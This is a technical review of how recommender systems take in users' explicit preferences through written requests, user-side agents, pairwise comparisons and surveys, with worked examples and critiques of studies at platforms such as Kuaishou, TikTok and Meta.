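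In a study of ordinary use, 19 Letterboxd users each spent eight minutes looking for films with filters only and eight minutes with filters and written requests. The order varied, and both sessions started from recommendations based on the user's own ratings. On a seven-point scale, users rated control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The largest difference was in how well they could express their preferences, at 6.2 and 3.2. *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating steerable recommenders, adds that steering should not take too much effort. Ratings for effort hardly differed between the two versions (3.6 and 3.4).

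With requests, 5% of the recommended films were ones the person had already seen, compared with 15% without. Participants marked 16% of the recommendations as interesting with requests and 14% without, which is not a significant difference. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests didn't reduce engagement, but a test with 19 people could easily miss a moderate drop, and pressing "Interested" during a short session is weak evidence of whether people would keep using a service. The participants were 27 years old on average and keen on film. The language models' training data probably included information about most of the films, an advantage the models wouldn't have with new posts.

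The study also provides little evidence about the balance between requests and habits, because it used w = 0.995. Carroll and colleagues call their formula an interpolation, which suggests that the request ranking received 99.5% of the weight and the behavioural ranking 0.5%. A film would then need a lead of 199 places in the behavioural ranking to offset being one place lower in the request ranking.

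CTRL-Rec scores items one at a time, so it can't handle a request about the whole list, such as "half comedies, half documentaries". An agent that assembles the list can handle such a request, and the agent doesn't have to belong to the platform.

### Agents that work from outside

A platform may choose not to accept requests, or may give them a weight close to zero. A user-side agent is software that works for the user without the platform's cooperation, for example in a browser extension.

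The simplest tools rearrange what the platform has already sent. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can work on a large scale. Its browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items on Facebook, Reddit and X and could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The experiment ran for six months with 9,386 people. The researchers chose the ranking rules, which were meant to reduce political hostility, so the experiment didn't test personal requests. In practice, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and little more than half of the 17,095 people who installed it kept it for a week and completed a survey.

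Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, goes beyond the list on the screen. His agent uses the "customers also bought" or "up next" links that many services show beside an item. Suppose that a user opens the page of a recent film, sees ten related films, all of them recent, and wants five from before 1990. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It gives a language model the titles collected so far and the user's requirement, and the model picks the title most likely to lead to something suitable.
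2. The agent opens that film's page in the background and adds the ten films recommended there to its collection.
3. After eight such rounds, the model chooses the final ten from everything collected.

If the first list contains one film from the early 1990s, its page may lead to films from the 1980s, and the pages for those films may lead to older ones. The model estimates each film's age from information it already has about the title, so the service doesn't have to provide labels.

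Sato tested this with 100 users from each of three datasets. For the service, he built a recommender that shows the nearest items in an embedding space, and he let the agent see only its output.

| Goal for a list of ten | Service's own list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five older and five newer films | 0% succeed | 68% succeed |
| As many film genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
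| As many music genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five household products under $19.99 and five at or above it | 16% succeed | 64% succeed |

The comparison also included iAgent, an earlier user-side agent that reorders the platform's list. It scored exactly the same as the service because it had to return the same ten items it received, and the measures ignore order. More seriously, Sato measured only the mix of each list, not whether the items suited the user. The instruction to the model can specify relevance, and items a few links away are likely to be related, but the experiment doesn't show how much relevance the user gives up for variety.

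The agent can't see the service's database or the behaviour of other users. In eight rounds it sees at most 90 items, under 0.4% of the 23,927 household products in the test, and it can't reach an item that the service never recommends beside another. The success rate for products stayed around 60% even when Sato allowed more rounds, apparently because product names reveal little about prices. Each page the user opens also causes eight more page loads. Sato suggests reusing recommendations saved during normal browsing, which would reduce the delay but limit the agent to pages the user has already visited.

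Some agents also let the user choose where recommendations come from. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) present a tool for the social network Bluesky. The user describes a feed in ordinary language, selects its sources, says what to include or leave out, and sets the ranking priorities. In *Position*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) argue for agents that consult many services and people, but point out that such an agent has to reveal something about the user to each of them. If someone wants a quiet vegetarian dinner after nine, the agent could ask a booking site only about free tables and a vegetarian community only about the food, so that neither learns the whole request.

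### Who should set the weight

An outside agent has to decide how far to trust the platform's ranking. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) studies when a person's history on other services justifies changing that ranking and when the agent should leave it unchanged. This is the same problem as w, except that the user's agent now makes the decision.

Carroll and colleagues leave open whether a platform should tune w with A/B tests, as it tunes its other weights, or give users a slider. But A/B tests only find the best weight for whatever the company measures, and they don't involve asking users how much their own words should count. Guo and colleagues compared videos that matched an interest the user had declared with other videos recommended to the same group of people. Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others, but they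 spent 10% less time on each matching video and skipped it within three seconds slightly more often. The comparison wasn't randomised, but a team that tuned w for viewing time would probably choose a lower value than one that tuned it for likes.

A slider has problems too. People put only a small part of what they want into words, so a user who turns w all the way up loses much of what the system has learned correctly about her. She also can't tell from the number how her list will change. With Maria's three posts, moving the slider from 0.75 to 3 would do nothing, and moving it past 3 would change the top post. A reasonable compromise is for the platform to use its data to find the values that produce visibly different lists, and for the user to choose among those lists. Maria would then decide whether she would rather read the journalist or the stranger.

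Some requests, such as "Never recommend me war movies", are rules and shouldn't involve a trade-off. Under a weighted sum, a war film with a high enough base score can still be recommended. Xu and colleagues' system first removes any post whose request score falls below a threshold, then blends the two scores for the rest. A threshold of 0.2 would remove Maria's angry post A at every value of w. But a strict rule makes scoring errors more serious. In a check against 1,029 cases labelled by people, the model's precision and recall were both about 75%, so it missed about a quarter of the matching posts.

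### Vague, conflicting and outdated requests

People are sometimes vague on purpose. One Letterboxd user began with a detailed request, then decided she didn't want exactly that and saw value in "deliberately underspecifying". A vague request gives many items almost the same request score. If the system adds raw scores, the base score then determines the order of those items, which is sensible. If it combines ranks instead, request scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become third, second and first place, so a vague request affects the result as much as a precise one. A system that uses ranks should lower w when the request scores are close together.

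People can also be vague by accident. When Maria objects to "posts like this", the system can offer her more specific objections to choose from. Xu and colleagues had a language model write such options for each post, naming a subtopic or style, and showed them beside fixed ones such as "spam". Users picked the tailored options 76% of the time. In a live test over several months, the full system reduced dismissed posts by 1.70% and disliked posts by 2.74%. Offering the options without acting on them produced no significant reduction in either. The test covered only these one-tap options, so it doesn't show how well the system handles sentences people write themselves.

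As requests accumulate, some will clash. The same system merges similar requests, strengthens those that recur, deletes contradictory records and adds related interests. Deleting is risky when requests only seem to contradict each other. Maria may have asked for "no plane crashes" in March and "more about aviation safety" in June, and a post about how engineers prevented an accident would satisfy both. If no available post can satisfy two requests, the system can favour the newer one, as with conflicting critiques, but it should tell her which older request it set aside. It should also mark the related interests as its own guesses, so that they never outrank something she wrote.

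How long a request should last depends on its type. "Need something short" should expire that evening, while a ban on war films should last until the user lifts it. "No politics after eight" should switch on and off each day. The system that Guo and colleagues describe keeps every interest a user has added or removed until she changes it, whereas interests inferred from behaviour can expire. This protects her corrections from being overwritten, but it also preserves requests she has forgotten. The system could ask her after a few months whether a request still applies, and she could answer with one tap.

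A request can also be satisfied temporarily. Someone who adds "Painting" still wants other videos, so the same system counts how many matching videos each user has recently seen, including those the ordinary recommender supplied. It promotes the interest less as the count rises and more again as the count decays. A six-day randomised test compared a version that updated these counts daily with one that updated them in real time and adjusted how much they reduced promotion. The latter scored 15.4% lower on a measure of days on which one topic flooded the feed.

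## Rankings and comparisons between items

Comparing two items is easier for Maria than writing a request, which requires her to know what she wants and put it into words. The system shows her a post about a restored biplane beside a report of a plane crash, and she picks the one she would rather see. The system learns which post she prefers, but not how strongly she prefers it or whether she cares much for either.

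### From a choice to a score

A common way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assigns each item a score s and assumes that a person will choose a over b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Under this formula, even a person whose tastes never change can answer inconsistently. With a lead of 1, two answers to the same question agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

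After each answer, the system raises the score of the chosen item and lowers the score of the other. Each score changes by the step size multiplied by (1 − P), where P is the probability the model had given that answer. Suppose both scores start at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The model gives the biplane a 50% chance, Maria picks it, and each score moves by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The scores are now 0.25 and −0.25, and the model gives the biplane about a 62% chance of being picked next time. If she picks it again, the scores move by only 0.19. If she picks the crash report instead, they move by 0.31, because the model had given that answer only a 38% chance, and the crash report goes slightly ahead.

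Recommenders calculate scores from features or embeddings, rather than giving every post an independent score, so that this answer can also change the scores of other posts. Suppose each post has one number for aviation and one for accidents, so that the biplane is (1, 0) and the crash report is (1, 1). Maria's weights on both features start at 0. The posts differ only in the second number, so her choice lowers her weight on accidents to −0.25 and leaves her weight on aviation unchanged. Every accident post now scores lower. If the two posts had also differed in length and tone, the update would have changed those weights too, although she may not have cared about either.

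### Ordering more than two items

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks her favourite from the full list, then her favourite from the rest, and so on. With w = exp(s) for each item, the probability of the order a, b, c is

P(a, b, c) = w_a / (w_a + w_b + w_c) × w_b / (w_b + w_c)

If the three weights are 4, 2 and 1, this is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. With only two items, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

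People often sort items into liked and not liked without ranking the ones they like. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, point out that using the Plackett-Luce model then requires adding up the probabilities of every possible order of the liked items. Ten liked films have 3,628,800 possible orders, and even a shortcut leaves about a thousand terms. They replace the sum with a simpler quantity, the probability that ten random draws would produce each liked film exactly once. This is never higher than the exact probability, so training a model to increase it raises a lower bound on the exact probability. But the approximation can be far too low. If a person likes a and b but not c in the example above, the exact probability is 0.61 and the approximation is 0.33.

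### Choosing the next question

Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 105 for 15 items (*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, 2026). Finding only the favourite takes 14 questions if the answers are consistent, since each answer can eliminate an item. A system can do better still by choosing each question based on the previous answers.

One method is to ask the question whose answer is expected to give the most information. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to Maria disliking accident posts and enjoying them. If she dislikes them, she will pick the biplane over the crash report 90% of the time, and if she enjoys them, 10% of the time. Overall, she is equally likely to pick either post, so her answer has one bit of uncertainty. If her taste were already known, 0.47 bits would remain. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information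 her answer is expected to give about her taste. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses this quantity, called mutual information, to choose questions about a new user's criteria.

Other methods are approximations. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes one whose rules include "choice balance", which favours pairs where either answer is about equally likely. Balance alone isn't enough, because Maria is about equally likely to choose either of two similar biplane posts whether or not she dislikes accidents, so her choice gives no information about that. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by training several models and asking about the pairs on which their predictions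 disagree most.

A system can also choose questions by how much they are likely to improve the recommendation. Suppose a crash report is worth 1 to Maria if she enjoys accident posts and 0 if she doesn't, while a biplane post is worth 0.6 either way. If the system doesn't ask her anything, its best recommendation is a biplane post, worth 0.6. If it asks her to choose between the two and she picks the crash report, the probability that she enjoys accident posts rises to 90%, so another crash report is worth an expected 0.9. If she picks the biplane, the best recommendation is still worth 0.6. Both answers are equally likely, so asking raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.75.

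Suppose the system also has an interview with a museum pilot that is worth 0.95 to her in either case. It should recommend the interview whatever she answers, so the question wastes her time even though her answer would still provide 0.53 bits of information. A system that measures expected improvement can stop asking once no question is worth the effort.

The choice of question matters most when people answer only a few. One choice between two items supplies at most one bit of information, so finding a person's favourite among a thousand equally likely films takes at least ten answers, or 19 if each supplies 0.53 bits. Few people would answer that many, so systems start with information from other users. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) tested this approach on music with a decision tree, in which each answer determines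 the next question. A tree that asked about pairs of items outperformed one that asked about single items after the same number of interactions. But the experiment simulated the answers from listening logs, so it didn't test whether new users would find the pairs easy to judge.

### Asking while recommending

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, note that a recommender can reduce its uncertainty by asking people about their preferences or by exploring, which means showing an item partly to see how the person responds. Bandit methods manage the risk that this item will be worse for the person than the best option the recommender already knows.

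One such method adds a bonus for uncertainty. If item A is estimated at 0.7, give or take 0.05, and item B at 0.6, give or take 0.3, the system compares the upper ends, 0.75 and 0.9, and shows B. If Maria dislikes B, its estimate falls and A returns to the top. Another method, Thompson sampling, randomly picks one version of her tastes that fits the evidence so far, picking likelier versions more often, and recommends the best item for that version.

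A duelling bandit learns from comparisons. It can make two such random picks and show the best item for each, side by side. While the system knows little about Maria, the two items usually differ, and her choice is informative. As it learns more, both picks lead to the same item more often, and it can recommend that item without asking, so it asks fewer questions without anyone having to set a limit. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) combines this kind of selective questioning with past choices by similar users.

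Bandits can also learn from clicks in much the same way. But a click on one of two posts in a feed is an engagement signal, which could reflect the post's position or a misleading headline. It is direct feedback only if the user knows that they are answering a question.

### Comparisons and star ratings

A star rating depends on the item and on how the person uses the scale that day. Maria might give the biplane four stars and the crash report three on Monday, then three and two on Friday when she is in a bad mood. A system that predicts stars would record that she likes both less, although she still ranks them in the same order. A comparison cancels out any shift that affects both items equally. It can also show which of two films she prefers when she would give both four stars.

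Studies from the 2010s found advantages for both star ratings and pairwise comparisons. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) had people judge items by comparing pairs, giving stars, or assigning numbers in proportion to their liking, then asked them which of the resulting rankings they preferred. Stars were the most familiar format, but comparisons best reflected people's preferences, though they required slightly more answers. Assigning numbers was unintuitive and had no added benefit.

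*Simple Surveys* (2019) tested how well different survey formats predicted people's other answers about the safety of streets, the appeal of artworks and the funniness of animated images. A continuous scale predicted individual answers best but took the most time and mental effort. Comparisons also predicted individual answers well but predicted a group's average opinion poorly. A choice between two ratings predicted the group average well but individual answers poorly. A recommender that personalises its lists needs individual predictions, so these results favour the continuous scale if people will accept the extra effort, and comparisons if they want something quicker.

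Comparisons are quick to make. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) cites experiments in which comparisons took 60% less time than direct ratings. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), participants answered about 15 pairwise questions a minute, compared with eight to ten when they ranked or grouped several options. Participants most often felt that the system understood them when it asked about pairs, but they most often chose ranking as their favorite format. Ranking may also be more efficient than these speeds suggest, because ordering four items gives the order within all six pairs. However, participants were applying preferences that the researchers had described to them, and people may find it harder to rank by their own.

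The rating format can also change which item people prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had people score language-model responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The separate and paired scores ordered the responses differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. Because two scores can tie, each pair has three possible outcomes, and random answers would disagree about 67% of the time. The study suggests that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, asking the same person more often in one format won't remove the disagreement.

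### Noise or a difference in taste

If 60% of users choose A over B, every user may lean slightly towards A, or 60% may always choose A and 40% always choose B. A Bradley-Terry model with one score per item treats the two cases alike. The difference matters for a recommender, which could give every user their favourite in the second case.

Asking each user the same question twice would distinguish the cases. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A, a user's two answers will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If everyone has a fixed preference, the two answers will always agree. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user. A personalised model can instead use each user's answers about other items, if its features capture what people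 disagree about.

Giving each item one score also rules out cyclic preferences, even for a single person. Maria may prefer a short post to a long one, the long one to a video because it is better researched, and the video to the short post because it has footage. No three scores can reproduce all of these choices. More broadly, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that it is a strong assumption that a single score explains people's choices.

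### Comparing whole histories

A person can enjoy every video in an evening and still regret the evening. To learn about such effects, a system can compare whole histories of use instead of single items. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes how researchers in 2017 had people compare fragments of a software agent's behaviour. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers now use for chatbots. In this method, a reward model learns to predict people's choices.

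Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, applied the idea to a short-video platform. Each history in their comparisons covers 100 recommendation requests. A reward model r̂ gives every recommendation a number based on the user's state and the item shown, and the sum is the history's score. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(history 1 over history 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ r̂₁ − Σ r̂₀)))

Each label only shows which total should be higher, so the model needs many pairs to learn which recommendations raise the total. It can then score single recommendations, which lets the recommender train on frequent rewards instead of a delayed signal of whether a user comes back.

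In the paper's experiments, a program labelled the pairs by comparing how long and how often people used the app. No person labelled them, although the paper calls the method learning from "human preferences". A user who averaged ten requests per visit got level 2 for a visit with 25 requests and level 0 for a visit with nine. A user who typically returned after 24 hours got level 3 for returning after eight hours. The program added up the levels and labelled the history with the higher total as preferred, so the 20,000 labels are based on the researchers' decision that more use is better.

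Xue and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could supply such labels, because anyone can see whether a user is becoming more active. But the workers would be judging from a stranger's activity log, which doesn't show whether someone who returns every eight hours is happy with the app or can't stop using it. To learn what Maria wants, the system would have to ask her, for example by showing her summaries of two past weeks and asking which she would rather repeat.

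In tests on logs from about 100,000 users, PrefRec beat the best alternative by 21% on the length of visits and 55% on their frequency. The tests estimated how a new recommender would perform by giving more weight to logged visits it would probably have produced, and scored those visits with the same levels the labelling program had used. The results are evidence that comparisons can convey an engagement goal to a recommender, which would be useful if the comparisons came from users.

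### Where preference pairs come from

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. In a recommender, the outputs are usually items. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula with this score for item e:

s(e) = β · log(π(e) / π_ref(e))

Here π(e) is the probability that the model recommends e to this user, π_ref(e) is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, and β sets how much a change counts. Suppose the earlier copy gave the biplane and the crash report 1% each, and the model now gives them 2% and 0.5%. With β = 1, the scores are 0.69 and −0.69, which gives a predicted 80% chance that Maria prefers the biplane. If she chose it, training widens the gap. The calculation is the same whether she chose the biplane, bought it or just scrolled past the other post, so what the model learns depends on who or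 what made the pairs.

Some of the newest systems derive comparisons from purchases. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that compares candidate responses by a score based on purchases, or by a broader business score if neither response led to a purchase. When that evidence is weak, the model can use the past performance of each type of response to choose the preferred one.

*DynamicPO* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that take the chosen items from users' behaviour and treat items they skipped or never touched as rejected. These rejected items are plentiful, but training on more of them eventually made recommendations worse. Most were easy to tell from the chosen item, and training kept widening the gap between them and the chosen item while neglecting those that were harder to distinguish. The share of rejected items that the model rated at least as highly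 as the chosen one rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, even as the training error fell. The proposed method concentrates on these hard cases, which improved accuracy on music, book and game data.

That remedy is risky when nobody has rejected the items. If the model rates an untouched book above the one Maria read, it may have misjudged her taste or found a book she would love. The accuracy test can't distinguish these explanations, because it counts every pick other than the user's actual next choice as wrong.

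Zhu and colleagues used ratings that people gave deliberately. On MovieLens, they treated five-star films as the chosen items and random unrated films as the rejected ones. A second version also used the differences between star levels, which raised the ranking score NDCG@5 from 0.065 to 0.073 for their smallest model. The finer judgements therefore contained useful information, although the second version still used unrated films in place of films that people disliked.

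Xu and colleagues combined feedback from people with guesses by language models to build training pairs of posts for their feed system at Meta. Some pairs came from users who had pressed "Show less" or dismissed a post. Where users gave no such feedback, several language models voted on which post better fitted the user's stated interests. Training on these pairs raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.0% to 79.5%. The same language models had labelled the test set, but they agreed with people on 96% of a set of cases that several people had reviewed.

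Agreement between language models is weaker evidence. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two models judged which of two answers a given student would prefer, and they agreed in 80.7% of the cases where neither was indifferent. The paper's two authors agreed on only 69.6% of the comparisons they both labelled. The models could agree more often because they judge more carefully, or because they share stereotypes about students.

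*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) took its pairs from users' answers to a survey at Kuaishou, a short-video company. A video with a better answer counted as preferred to one with a worse answer. In a week-long live test on two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and viewing time rose. Of the five systems, this is the clearest case of users' deliberate answers changing a live ranking, but the users judged each video separately. None of the five systems built its pairs by asking a user to choose between two items.

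### What a choice leaves out

Preferences can change with the situation. Maria may choose a long essay over a cartoon at breakfast but the cartoon at night. A model that ignores the time of day will score the two about equally and be wrong at both times. Engineers can add the time, the device or her current request to the model, but each addition splits an already small number of answers among more situations.

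Choices also depend on the other options on the screen. Suppose the biplane and the crash report have equal scores, so Maria picks each half the time. If the system adds a second report of the same crash, the Plackett-Luce model gives each of the three posts a one-third chance. But someone torn between planes and crashes would probably still pick the biplane about half the time.

Comparisons also don't measure how much a person likes each item in absolute terms. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability in the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models unchanged, so the same answers could come from a person who loves every item or one who is bored by all of them. If Maria dislikes both posts but has to pick one, the system will raise the score of the one she dislikes less and may show her more posts like it.

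A "neither" button would avoid this forced choice. The system could treat closing the app as an option with a fixed score of 0, so "neither" would mean both posts score below 0. Scores would then have a meaningful zero point, and the system could shorten the list when too few items scored above it. But a platform could also learn whether posts are good enough by asking about one post at a time.

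## Surveys as a continuous training signal

If Maria dislikes both the biplane and the crash report, she can say so about either one when the system asks a question such as "Are you satisfied with this video?" But platforms rarely ask such questions, and most people ignore them. Li and colleagues report that at Kuaishou, the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and users respond less than 2% of the time. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

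A few thousand answers a day can still affect everyone's recommendations, because the platform uses them to train a model that predicts how people would have answered about everything else. It repeats five steps:

1. Pick views at random and ask one question about the item.
2. Weight the answers to correct for the fact that some people answer more often than others.
3. Train a model to predict the answer from what the platform knows about the user and the item.
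4. Calculate this prediction for every candidate item and add it to the ranking formula.
5. Keep asking, and retrain the model as new answers arrive.

The fourth step adds one term to the formula:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i) + w_s · p_s(u, i)

Here p_s(u, i) is the predicted chance that user u would give a certain answer about item i, and w_s is the weight the platform gives that prediction. *USM* (Yu, Wen et al., 2024) describes a version at TikTok with several such terms. One predicts whether the user would answer "I don't like it", and others predict whether she would call the video inappropriate for a particular reason, such as being sexually suggestive.

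### When to ask

Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that surveys, unlike likes, record dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction and aren't influenced by other users' answers. But the timing of the question affects which videos the answers cover. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so that people have seen enough to judge. The model therefore gets no answers about videos that people swipe away after two seconds, and has to predict what those answers would have been.

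*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta avoided this gap in a study of another survey question. The survey could follow any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. This covers the whole range of recommendations, but some users will have only glanced at the opening frame before answering.

### Correcting for who answers

Suppose heavy users are 10% of a platform's users but half of its survey respondents. Among respondents, 80% of heavy users and 50% of the others are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 65% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%). Weighting each group by its share of users lowers the rate to 53% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50%).

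A platform can make the same correction one answer at a time, by giving each answer a weight of

1 / P(answer | asked)

Say the platform asks 100,000 users one question each. It gets 500 answers from the 10,000 heavy users and 500 from the 90,000 light users. A heavy user had a 5% chance of answering, so each heavy user's answer gets a weight of 20. A light user had a 0.56% chance, so each light user's answer gets a weight of 180. With these weights, the satisfied answers add up to 400 × 20 + 250 × 180 = 53,000 out of 100,000, which is again 53%. When the platform trains its model, an error on a light user's answer counts nine times as much as an error on a heavy user's.

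The right figure also depends on what the platform wants to average over. If it samples views instead of users, it surveys heavy users more often. Suppose heavy users account for half of all views and everyone is equally likely to answer. Then 65% is correct for the average view and 53% for the average user. TikTok's weights correct only for the chance of answering a survey once it appears, so people who see more surveys still count for more.

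The platform has to estimate each person's chance of answering. TikTok trains a second model for this, and one of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before. Yu and colleagues tested whether the weights helped with reluctant users. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). AUC for the satisfaction survey rose from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer, and from 0.67 to 0.72 in the next quarter. In live tests, the share of survey answers rating a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%.

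This check can only use reluctant people who did answer, so it cannot measure the views of those who never did. Weighting assumes that the people who answered resemble those in their group who didn't. If the light users in the example who didn't answer were only 40% satisfied, the true figure for all users would be about 44%, but the weighted estimate would still be 53%.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few answers count much more than others. By the standard formula (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted answers give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones. Bakhshi and colleagues balanced the people who answered against the rest by age, region, activity and time on the platform, then trimmed the most extreme weights to limit this loss of precision.

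Weighting the answers cannot correct for people who tap one at random to dismiss the question, a limitation Yu and her co-authors acknowledge in their model. If a fifth of the answers are random, split evenly between satisfied and unsatisfied, a video that satisfies 90% of viewers appears to satisfy 82%, and one that satisfies 10% appears to satisfy 18%. The two videos stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks.

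### From a few answers to a prediction for every view

A few thousand survey answers are far too few to train a large neural network from scratch to predict what satisfies people. But the main ranking model has already learned to predict likes, skips and viewing time from billions of records, so a much smaller model can take those predictions as inputs and learn only how they relate to survey answers.

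Suppose the small model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. From other people's answers it has learned to start at −1, add 2 times the chance that the user watches to the end, add 5 times the chance of a like, and subtract 30 times the chance of "not interested". (The numbers are invented.)

| Video | Watches to end | Like | "Not interested" | Total | Predicted satisfaction |
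|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 70% | 4% | 3% | −0.3 | 43% |
| Restored biplane | 50% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.6 | 65% |

Maria has never answered a survey, but the small model predicts that she would be happier with the biplane video, although she is more likely to watch the crash video to the end. It bases this prediction on the survey answers of people whose likely behaviour resembled hers. However, if two videos have identical inputs, the small model must give them the same score, even if she would enjoy one much more than the other. It can learn to combine what the main model has learned in a better way, but it needs additional inputs to account for anything the main model has missed.

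Kuaishou trains continuously on survey answers and behavioural data together. If both shared the same parameters, the large volume of behavioural data would soon erase the effect of the survey answers. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own small set of parameters alongside the main model. Each part can use the other's output, but behavioural data can't change the survey parameters, and the error in predicting survey answers can't change the main ones. They then use DPO to transfer what the survey part has learned to the main model, with the survey part replacing the frozen earlier copy. DPO changes the main model most where its preference for the video with the better survey answer is weaker than the survey part's.

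In the week-long live test, satisfaction increased, Kuaishou's measure of seven-day retention rose by about 0.04%, and viewing time rose by about 0.5%. The ranking model that serves users includes only the main part's predictions, so the survey changes recommendations without its own term in the formula.

### Meta's survey model

The User True Interest Survey model, which Meta described in January 2026, adds a small layer to the system behind Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Meta asks users in a random share of viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day, on a scale from 1 to 5, and weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse.

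Meta then converts the five answers into two, match or no match. This simplifies the model and reduces the effect of small differences in how people use the scale, but it loses some detail. Suppose all viewers give video A a 4, while half give video B a 5 and half give it a 3. Both videos average 4, but if 4 and 5 count as a match, A scores 100% and B scores 50%.

The small layer takes the main model's existing predictions as inputs, along with new features that describe the user's behaviour and interests and the content of the video. It outputs the probability that the video matches the user's interests. Meta uses this probability at two stages:

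- In final ranking, it is one more input to the formula. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.
- In retrieval, it helps to rebuild the user's interest profile, so that the system fetches more candidates that fit. Meta also trains retrieval models to imitate the survey model's predictions.

Meta first compared the model with its previous method, a set of rules that inferred interests from past engagement. Precision is the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, and recall is the share of users' actual matches that the method found.

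| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were matches. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rules found 178 of the 393 matches and wrongly flagged 191 others. The survey model found 260 and wrongly flagged 151. The old rules were weak, since a program that always answered "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time. The comparison therefore overstates what the survey adds. Comparing the survey model with the main model's own predictions of likes and viewing time would have been a harder test.

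Meta then ran an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that retention improved, but gives no number. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't report margins of error or the length of the test. Some of the improvement in ratings is to be expected, because the model was trained on the same survey question used to evaluate it. The drop in violations is smaller, but the model wasn't trained to predict them.

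Earlier survey models seem to have been less accurate. At the 2024 workshop of platform staff, five of the seven platforms said they already used item-level surveys in this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. Meta's figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 for the new model and 0.14 for the old rules, but the comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ.

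A correlation of 0.2 means that predictions for single views are weak. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a video with an above-average prediction has only a 56% chance of an above-average answer. But a recommender picks a few items from thousands, so even a poor predictor can noticeably improve the list. If the recommender picked the 1% of videos with the highest predictions, their answers would average about half a standard deviation above the mean.

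### Asking whether people will come back

Maria might say that a video matched her interests and still not care whether she saw another like it. Bakhshi and colleagues, also at Meta, proposed instead asking users how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", a question they call Retentive Relevance. They compared it with two other questions in separate surveys across 18 countries. Each survey drew between 58,000 and 77,000 answers.

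For each question, the researchers tested whether adding a person's answer helped a model predict whether that person would return the next day. The model already included data on the person's activity that day and over the past 28 days.

| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this? | 83.0% | 76.0% |
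| Worth your time? | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests? | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Meta uses the question about interests, word for word, for Reels, and credits the model that uses it with better retention. These findings are compatible because one well-matched video may do little to predict whether someone will return the next day, while weeks of better-matched videos could still bring them back more often.

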